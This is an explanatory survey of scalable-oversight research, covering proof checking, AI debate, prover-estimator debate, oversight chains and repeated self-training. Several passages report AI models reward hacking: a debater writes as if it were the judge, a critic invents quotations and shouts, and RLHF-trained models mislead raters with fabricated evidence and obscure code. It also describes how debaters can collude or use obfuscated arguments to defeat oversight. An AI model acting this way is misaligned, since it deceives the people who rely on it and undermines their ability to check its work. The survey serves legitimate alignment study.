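A correct formal proof can also come with a paper that claims something else. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of the 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily assume so. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid flow does not match the written proof. Such mismatches would put wrong labels into LeanPRM, which relies on a model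 to catch them.

Developers who reward a model when Lean accepts its proof need to set the formal statement before the model starts, because a model that could write both the statement and the proof might earn the reward by proving something easier. The Riemann hypothesis was well protected against this because its formal statement was already in Mathlib.

A passing check also doesn't show why a theorem is true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems. It is still incomplete and reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. Five days after Alpöge's release, a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a Lean version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, which passed the same kinds of checks. A developer who wanted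 a model to prefer the shorter proof, or one that mathematicians can learn from, would therefore need another source of reward. DeepSeek's experts judged a little more than correctness when they gave only half marks to sound proofs that left out details.

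## Debate: a person judges between two arguing models

A proof checker can label only formal mathematics, and experts can grade only proofs they can follow. Debate is a way to get a training signal on questions the judge could not answer alone. Two models argue, a less capable judge picks the winner, and training rewards each model for winning.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. Two models see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One model's gain is the other's loss, and the models can train by playing against copies of themselves, as AlphaGo Zero did. A reward model can stand in for the person in most debates. After training, a developer can use the model's opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

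"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which someone asks two models, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of objections and replies, so it doesn't cover everything that matters for the choice. But if both models argue as well as they can, each will pick the line that is best for its side, so the judge can learn something from the result about the arguments they left out. Similarly, a novice can guess which of two Go professionals is stronger from the score of one game.

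The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a model wins more often by being honest, and training will make it more honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a given kind of question. Their rules are meant to help by letting both models give the same answer, so that neither has to defend a falsehood, and by letting a model win if it refutes just one of its opponent's statements.

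### How one checkable step can settle a large question

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 1,000,000. The correct answer is 78,498, but one model, Alice, says 78,499. The judge can't count that many primes, but can add two numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 78,499. At least one of them is wrong, and the other model, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, the judge tests it, and Alice loses. If she had given the correct count, Bob would have had no wrong count to point to. Doubling the range adds one more split.

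Irving and colleagues generalize the argument using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They model the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A model that copies this judge's answers can solve only the problems the judge can solve, a class called P. A model that proposes solutions for the judge to check can also solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. With debate, the models can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns, and computer scientists widely believe that many of its problems lie outside NP.

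The theorem assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy for debates that people judge. Later theory suggests that the judge may need to look at very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many pieces the judge must look at. For any problem that debate can solve efficiently, this number needs to grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so squaring the size roughly doubles the number.

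Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network trained to recognize a digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the lying program had to name its digit at the start, and 74.4% of the time when it did not. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not fake one, so the judge always had some real evidence.

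### Stories the judge has not read

In 2018, language models could not hold a useful debate. Researchers who later tested debate in ordinary language often gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, to imitate a gap in ability.

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on research at New York University and Anthropic, describes a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi and David Rein. They hired members of the university's debate team as debaters, because language models weren't reliable enough yet. The debaters had full access to a story that takes 20 to 45 minutes to read. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about the story, but saw only the excerpts the debaters quoted.

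For comparison, some judges talked to a single adviser, who was assigned the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Researchers call this consultancy and use it as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF, where nobody argues against the model. In the later stages, judges of debates were right about 84% of the time. Judges were right more often with debate than with a single adviser, by about ten percentage points, and the debates were 68% as long as the consultancies. But even after months of practice, judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

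Akbir Khan, Dan Valentine, John Hughes and colleagues found a similar advantage in 2024 with language models as debaters, according to another talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge was right more often. When a single adviser became more persuasive, the judge was right less often, but this comparison was flawed because the AI judge believed the adviser about 90% of the time, and a judge who always believes an adviser assigned a side at random will be right only half the time.

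Hiding the story probably makes debate look better than it would on other tasks. A debater can often settle a question by quoting the right passage, which the judge knows is genuine. This helps the judge find evidence but doesn't show that debate helps anyone follow difficult reasoning. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage in these experiments weakens when the judge can also see the passage. They also point out that a single adviser is a weak baseline if it has to defend answers it would not have given.

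### Judges who can see everything

In 2024, Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weaker language models judge debates between stronger ones on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge lacked skill rather than information. Debate's gains over a single adviser were smaller on these tasks than on those where the judge lacked information. Debate also did not consistently beat a judge answering alone, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

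Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps such judges. In their version, one model writes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree or disagree with it. Both then argue for their views, and the judge says whether the solution is correct. The researchers tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. They scored the judge on how well it recognized both correct and incorrect solutions.

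Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points compared with a single adviser for three pairs, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, and made no difference for the other two. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and the judges checked far less for themselves once a critic had spoken, much like the DeepMind fact-checkers who saw the AI's verdict.

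Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update that added mathematics problems, instead described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. It also found that a single critique gave almost all of the benefit and that further rounds added nothing measurable. On these tasks, then, debate worked much like the critics that OpenAI gave its contractors.

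Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each topic, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants who read one of these debates chose the statement they thought was true before and after reading, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The accuracy of people who heard from a single adviser did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

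This is encouraging but weak evidence. People who forgot their first choice and guessed would have ended at 50%, so part of the rise from 41.3% could have happened without any insight. The difference between the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could also be chance, because the percentages fit groups of only 92 and 80 people. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

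Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that was just short of statistical significance. These judges started out knowing far more about the topics than the people did, so debate had less room to help them.

### Training models to win debates

A more accurate judge is useful for training only if the model that learns from the verdicts also improves. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained models to win debates about long texts. Judges answered more accurately after the debaters were trained, but training a single adviser to persuade had no such effect. However, the researchers told the debaters which side to defend, so training could make them better at arguing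 but could not teach them to choose the right answer.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give better answers using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge replaces the human raters. The model was of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training.

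The task was competition mathematics. One copy of the model, Alice, solves a problem. Another copy, Bob, sees her solution and writes a short critique. The judge reads both and decides eight times, independently, whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favor, and Bob's is the share against her. Training in both roles updates the same network. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison where they rewarded the model directly for correct answers.

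| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. The judge could solve only 66.7% of these problems itself, and both models trained on its verdicts did better. The debate-trained model outscored the judge by eight points, and the model trained without a critic outscored it by about six. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, a student can surpass its supervisor even when the supervision doesn't improve.

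The larger benefit came later in training. Without a critic, Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell while her reward kept rising, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions included comments written as if she were the judge or Bob. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob as the critic, the judge stayed about as accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. On a task without known answers, nobody can see when accuracy starts to fall, so not having to stop training at the right moment matters more than two extra points.

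The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, as is common in RLHF. The model learned to exploit this judge even faster. The researchers suggest that tricks for fooling a judge may work on almost any question, while mathematical skills apply to fewer, so a model can learn the tricks from a small number of problems.

The critique still helped when they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Letting Alice reply to Bob helped more, and brought accuracy almost back to the level of debates with the normal judge. In another test, they told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, because solving the problem correctly was the easier way to win. This is a mild test, since training might not remove a learned tendency to deceive so easily.

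The critic, Bob, also learned to hack the judge. He gets more reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. Although instructed to confirm correct solutions, he rarely did so by late training. In early experiments with no length limit, he wrote very long critiques and soon won almost every debate. The method worked only after the researchers limited his critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also prevents him from fully explaining a subtle error. Against the weakened judge, he invented quotations and wrote in bold capitals.

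In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Developers would keep only Alice's solutions, so Bob's lying may not matter as long as Alice improves. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton concede that Bob's behavior doesn't inspire confidence, since the limit that keeps him from fooling the judge may also keep the judge from hearing about real flaws.

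The judge seems to be a large part of the problem. In a separate experiment, Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when rewarded directly for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's decisions are too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change.

Whether the critic needs training is still unclear. Kenton and colleagues found that critics that were not trained alongside Alice gave results no better than having no critic. They also cite another group's experiment, which picked the best of many sampled answers instead of training a model. Adding a critic raised accuracy in that experiment, but optimizing the critic added little. In another experiment they cite, debate training made solutions more accurate while the critic increasingly fooled the judge.

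The evidence for debate training comes mostly from one set of experiments on one kind of task. The main comparison pools three training runs without a critic and four with one. Its statistics treat repeated answers to the same problem as independent, so the two-point difference is less certain than the paper's figures suggest. The experiments also don't test the argument about a single checkable step. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and finding a mistake in Alice's reasoning doesn't settle that, so the judge may have had to solve the problem itself.

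No person judged these debates. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect each generation of AI systems to judge the next, while people design the rules and audit the results. They warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try to win. Two models that already shared a harmful aim could cooperate to fool the judge.

### A false argument whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob had to know which half of the range contained the lie. If just one half was wrong at each of the 20 splits and he could only guess which, his chance of guessing right every time would be less than one in a million. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

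*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) found that the problem also arises in practice. The researchers ran debates about physics questions with people as debaters and judges, and devised rules against various tricks. For example, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so a new rule lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater about what an earlier statement meant. But the researchers found no rule against what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion where both debaters know that some step is wrong but neither knows which one.

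Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors other than itself, and supports this with two statements:

1. It has no such factor below a certain number X.
2. It has no such factor above X.

Quick tests show that the number is not prime, so at least one statement must be false, but those tests don't reveal the factors. An honest debater who could always say which statement was false could find the factors by trying different values of X, and finding the factors is an extremely hard problem.

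A judge might see through this example, since the honest debater can explain that factoring is hard. Barnes and Christiano found less obvious cases for every physics question they studied. To build one, a debater assumes a plausible claim that would support the false answer and has about an even chance of being true, then adds more claims of the same kind. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about one in a thousand. The debater can then use several false claims as premises without knowing which ones are false.

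An honest argument can look almost the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. It too may have many steps that all have to be right. A dishonest opponent can say there must be an error somewhere without pointing to it, which is what an honest opponent would say about an obfuscated argument. Checking a few steps at random rarely helps. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 20 finds it only 2% of the time.

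Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a debate only if the argument is short enough to search for errors, or if its conclusion would hold despite a few. They think many important decisions can't be justified this way. An expert may be rightly confident from long experience but unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. They expect the same difficulty for iterated amplification, which also relies on splitting questions into parts.

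Debaters could avoid the problem of hidden flaws by writing out the whole argument in a form that people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Debates that examine only one branch of the argument avoid this length, but they allow flaws to stay hidden again.

### Prover-estimator debate

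*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until a person can judge what remains.

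Suppose Alice's argument needs all ten of its steps to be true, but one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give every step a probability of 90%. Alice can't point to a step where this is a poor estimate, because she knows no more than he does. Since all ten steps are unlikely to be true, the judge has no reason to accept her conclusion. So when neither debater can find a flaw, Bob now wins instead of losing.

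Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is obfuscated, without needing much more computing power than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if she can split her claim into parts that she can solve and the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly affect the conclusion.

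A chain of 100 necessary steps fails this condition. If Bob gives each true step a probability of 99% and treats the steps as independent, the conclusion gets a probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Alice would have to show that 99% is too low, which is hard for any single step. An argument that needs only most of 100 tests to succeed is much safer, because slightly lowering the probability of each test barely changes the probability of the conclusion. In code review, for example, Alice could win with a broad set of tests that together show her program works, even if Bob doubts each one a little.

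The method therefore rejects some true claims. If every argument Alice can find for a true answer is unstable, she loses, because the judge can't tell her argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this acceptable, since they think people should distrust an argument that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgments. Rejecting such arguments could be a serious limitation in fields like mathematics, where a long proof needs every step to be correct.

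The proof also assumes that people judge the simplest questions correctly and that training finds strategies close to the best ones. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with one to eight billion parameters this way, using questions about long stories. Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The prover often made claims that had little to do with the one they were supposed to support, and its behavior hardly changed during training. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what reinforcement learning can teach a model. But their models were small and the feedback was noisy, so larger models might still learn the task.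 They did not test obfuscated arguments, because the models had already failed to learn ordinary ones.

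## Whether the gains last over repeated rounds

Except for the board-game programs, the systems described so far went through only a few rounds of improvement. The permutation learner needed five doublings, and DeepSeek relied on automatic proof labels for two rounds. Supervising models far more capable than today's could take many rounds, each depending on a model from the round before.

### Accumulating errors

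Errors compound over many steps, as they do in the long chain of argument in prover-estimator debate. If 100 independent steps are each 99% reliable, they all succeed only 37% of the time. For 1,000 steps, the figure is about 0.004%. To get through 100 steps without an error 99% of the time, a system needs 99.99% reliability at every step.

Voting at each step can supply that reliability. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, for all of them. Each call covered a single move and contained only the current position, the previous move and the strategy,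 so the model didn't have to track a long history.

For each move, the system kept collecting answers from the model until one had three more votes than any other. It threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these suggested the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

Suppose the model gives the right move with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, then

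chance that the right move wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table shows what this means for a model that gets 0.2% of moves wrong.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | 1 in 500 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 4 in a million | 1.5% |
| 3 votes | About 8 in a billion | 99.2% |

Each additional vote in the required lead makes a wrong move about 500 times rarer, so a lead of four would be enough for a billion moves. A model this accurate usually needs only three votes to reach a lead of three.

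The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so nobody had to work out how to split the problem, a step that volunteers in Ought's experiments struggled with. Every move has one correct answer, and a program can count votes by checking which answers match. Simple vote counting wouldn't work for essays comparing transit plans, because no two would match word for word.

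As with any majority vote, more voting makes things worse at a step where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If it gives that answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right move only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it only 2% of the time.

Rounds of training differ from moves in a puzzle, because a later round can correct an earlier mistake. A simple formula shows what matters:

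new error rate = a × old error rate + b

Here a is the share of errors that survive amplification, and b is the rate of new errors that distillation adds. Suppose a model starts with an error rate of 20%, and in each round amplification removes half the errors and distillation adds 2 percentage points. The error rate falls to 12%, 8% and 6% over the first three rounds and levels off at 4%. In general it approaches b/(1 − a), and more rounds cannot bring it below that level.

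The floor on the error rate can't be determined from the result of one round. If amplification removes 80% of the errors and distillation adds 8 points, the first round also cuts the error rate from 20% to 12%. But the second round cuts it only to 10.4%, and it never falls below 10%. Both a and b can also change. Helpers that remove half of a weak model's errors may remove only a tenth of a strong model's, and if distillation still adds 2 points, the floor is 20%.

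### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Some plans for supervising very capable AI use a chain of models. People have a model they trust oversee a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, they trust the stronger model too and have it oversee the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely it is that every step in such a chain succeeds.

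They treat each step as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat the oversight. Each player has an Elo rating for the game, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give the overseer an even chance, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

A player's Elo rating in the game depends on its general ability. The researchers measured general ability by a second Elo rating, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assume that skill at a game is flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when further ability no longer helps. Models that wrote programs for a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

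Every step of the chain has to succeed, so with n steps

chance that the whole chain succeeds = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p comes from the formula for a single game. More steps mean that each overseer faces an opponent closer to its own ability, but they also create more opportunities to fail.

Suppose the final opponent is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both sides. The result then depends on whether the game favors the overseer. The table compares a game that gives overseers a 400-point advantage over equally able opponents with one that gives them no advantage.

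| Steps | 400-point advantage: each step | 400-point advantage: whole chain | No advantage: each step | No advantage: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 32% | 3% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |

With the advantage, a single step is an even match, because the opponent's greater ability cancels out the overseer's lead. Two steps are better, because each overseer faces an opponent only 200 points more able and so keeps a 200-point lead in the game. Beyond two steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of easier games. Without the advantage, the overseer is the weaker player at every step, however small, so adding steps only adds chances to fail.

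A chain matters more when the gap is wide. If the final opponent is 800 points ahead and overseers still have a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and four steps 33%. Engels and colleagues also prove that when the game strongly favors overseers, the best number of steps approaches

n = gap in general ability × ln(10) / 400

or about one step for every 174 points.

Even the best of these chains would be far from acceptable in other dangerous industries. The paper cites an American requirement that aircraft cause fewer than one fatality in 100,000 hours. In the example with a 400-point gap, tripling the overseers' advantage to 1,200 points raises the chance of success with two steps to 99.4%, which still leaves about one failure in 160 attempts.

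The researchers had real language models play four oversight games against each other and fitted ratings to the results. For a 400-point gap in general ability, they estimate that the best chain succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games. Success becomes less likely as the gap widens. The debate figure is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

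The games also differed in how ability translated into skill. In debate, more capable models were better judges but not noticeably more persuasive debaters, at least on one set of questions about common misconceptions. In a game about hidden flaws in code, added ability helped the opponents more than the overseers. A designer who can choose the form of oversight should prefer one in which overseers start ahead and gain more than their opponents as models improve.

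These estimates are very uncertain. The researchers measured single games and calculated the result of a chain without running one. Their calculation treats the steps as independent, but the same weakness might appear at several steps, or a later step might make up for an earlier mistake. The researchers also told models to act as opponents rather than training them to deceive. The estimates extend straight lines fitted to today's models, and Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of general ability. Finally, each game is either won or lost, whereas real supervision could leave a model mostly trustworthy.

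Engels and colleagues add a calculation for a developer who has to succeed again and again. If each attempt at oversight has probability p of failing and one failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% risk each time, it falls below one half after 69 attempts.

### Training against a fixed judge

A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may be less accurate during training, because training favors whatever the judge rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the harm this does in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. Then they optimized a language model's answers against a smaller reward model and tracked the large model's score, treating it as the true quality.

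In one experiment they sampled many answers and kept the one that the small reward model scored highest. The improvement in true quality followed this curve:

improvement = d × (α − β × d)

The number d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality rises until d reaches 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It then declines, and when d reaches 4 the answers are no better than at the start, even though the small reward model's scores have kept rising. A better reward model allows more training before the decline but does not prevent it. If β is halved, for example, quality peaks at d = 4 instead of 2, and the peak is twice as high.

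People are subject to the same pressure. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes per item to judge whether a model's output was correct. The model answered questions about long texts and wrote programs, both before and after ordinary RLHF. Training did not make it better at either task, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 points on the programs.

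Nobody had told the model to mislead people, but on the questions it learned to support wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. On the programs, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tried but failed more thorough ones. The evaluators had little time and no AI help, so these figures probably overstate the effect on careful raters with AI assistance. Still, if people in the next round use this model as their assistant, its help will be more persuasive but no more likely to be correct.

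Geoffrey Irving, who with Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, compares this with Go. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a Go program trained only to beat one opponent of fixed strength soon learns moves that work against that opponent and loses badly to a stronger one. Irving, once a strong amateur player, noticed the same tendency in himself. After too many games against much weaker players, he had to resist moves that only they would fall for.

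AlphaGo Zero largely avoided this problem because its opponent improved along with it. Irving believes that AI companies have been using models' critiques to reward other models since OpenAI's o1, but he isn't certain, as he hasn't worked at one of them in that period. He thinks such critiques extend training to tasks that are harder to check, but that "eventually it breaks down."

### Judges that make the same mistakes

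A developer could replace the judge in every round, so that the model can't keep exploiting the same weakness. This helps only if the new judge has different weaknesses. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. In a simplified form,

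similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or 65.3%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

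When models acted as judges, they gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. When a weak model trained a stronger one, the stronger model gained more if the two had different knowledge. More capable models tended to make more similar mistakes, as other research on correlated errors has found.

A second AI judge helps less as the models' remaining errors become more alike, so shared blind spots like those that threaten DeepSeek's automatic labels may become harder to remove with each round.

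Models may also favor their own work when it is visibly worse. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. The models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. This was a small set of tasks at one organization, but a model with this preference could discard the examples it would have learned most from if a training loop let it choose between its own answers and people's.

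### Training on filtered answers

The simplest way to repeat the loop without people is to have a model write many answers, keep those that pass a filter and train the next model on them. Whether this works depends on the filter. If the new model reproduces the mix of answers that passed, then

odds of a right answer after training = odds before × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

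Suppose a model is right half the time, and the filter accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The odds of a right answer triple each round, so accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then 96%. A filter that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate doesn't change the odds, however many answers it examines.

This calculation assumes the filter stays equally good at rejecting the remaining mistakes, but the mistakes it can detect disappear first. Suppose 50% of the original answers are right, 30% contain an error the filter usually detects, and 20% contain a convincing error. The filter accepts 90% of the right answers, 10% of those with a detectable error, and 95% of those with a convincing one.

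| Rounds of training | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 20 | 46% |

The first two rounds remove nearly all the noticeable errors, and accuracy improves. After that, accuracy slowly falls below its starting level because the filter accepts convincing errors slightly more often than right answers. An experimenter who stopped after two rounds would report a success. If the filter accepted right answers and convincing errors equally often, accuracy would level off at 71% instead of falling.

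Even with reliable filters, experiments have produced both gains and declines over repeated rounds. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 models write many solutions to mathematics and programming problems, kept those with the right final answer or a program that passed the tests, and trained the models on them. This worked better than training on human-written solutions. Further rounds kept helping in mathematics, with shrinking gains, but in programming most of the improvement came in the first round and more rounds made the model worse. The filter checked final answers reliably, but each round reused the same problems, so the model could overfit to them.

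When a model filters its own answers, the gains tend to end early. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the generation-verification gap for many models and found that it grew with pretraining compute. But when the cycle of generating, filtering and training was repeated, improvement leveled off within two or three rounds and the model's answers became less varied. A filter can only choose among the answers a model produces, so it helps little once those answers are all similar.

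With no filter at all, each model passes its random errors on to the next. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked this out for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each new model trains only on data generated by the previous one, the expected error after n rounds is n times the error after the first round. If the original data stays in the training set and each round's output is added to it, the error grows only by the factor

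1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times as large in the first case and about 1.63 times in the second. Experiments with small language models showed the same contrast. Keeping the human data thus prevents collapse, but it does not make the later models better than the first. For that, some step has to add information, such as a proof checker's verdict, the result of an experiment or a person's judgment.

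A loop also needs new problems to work on. Yang and colleagues survey ways to train models with less human supervision, and describe five levels that track who supplies the rewards and tasks as people withdraw. At the lowest level, people judge individual answers. At the second, reusable graders replace those judgments. At the third, rewards come from sources other than human evaluation, and at the fourth, models create their own tasks. At the highest level, which they treat as an ideal, the model, its rewards, tasks and environments develop together.

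Each transfer adds a way for training to fail. A model that writes its own exercises may keep writing ones that are familiar, unsolvable or unrelated to the real work. A model that practices in a simulated environment can learn from the simulation's mistakes. When the learner, the task writer and the judge all adapt to one another, their scores can improve while performance measured by an independent standard stays flat or falls. Yang and colleagues therefore argue for testing the learner, the feedback and the tasks separately, and they expect people to keep setting objectives and safety limits and conducting audits.

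### The dispute in 2026

None of these results settles whether supervision can keep up with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Irving, Yudkowsky and Christiano had all worked on the question for years and still disagreed about it in 2026.

Irving argues that scalable oversight could work but that nobody yet has good reason to rely on it. Now chief scientist of Resolution, a research organization he cofounded to work on aligning superintelligence, he told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies' plans all combine training a model's character, having models supervise themselves and monitoring them closely. The hope is that a model that behaves well enough will give its successors good feedback, so that they behave even better. Over 50 rounds, a deviation from good behavior that shrinks by 10% each round falls to less than 1% of its original size, while one that grows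 by 10% each round becomes 117 times as large. Irving thinks either could happen, and that some training methods may have no stable good outcome.

Irving doubts that experiments with today's models can tell the two apart, because the models' behavior may change abruptly once people can no longer follow what they are doing. He recalls that in 2022 DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without racist remarks. When the researchers then taught it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that more capable models may generalize better, but he thinks the companies are too confident that they will.

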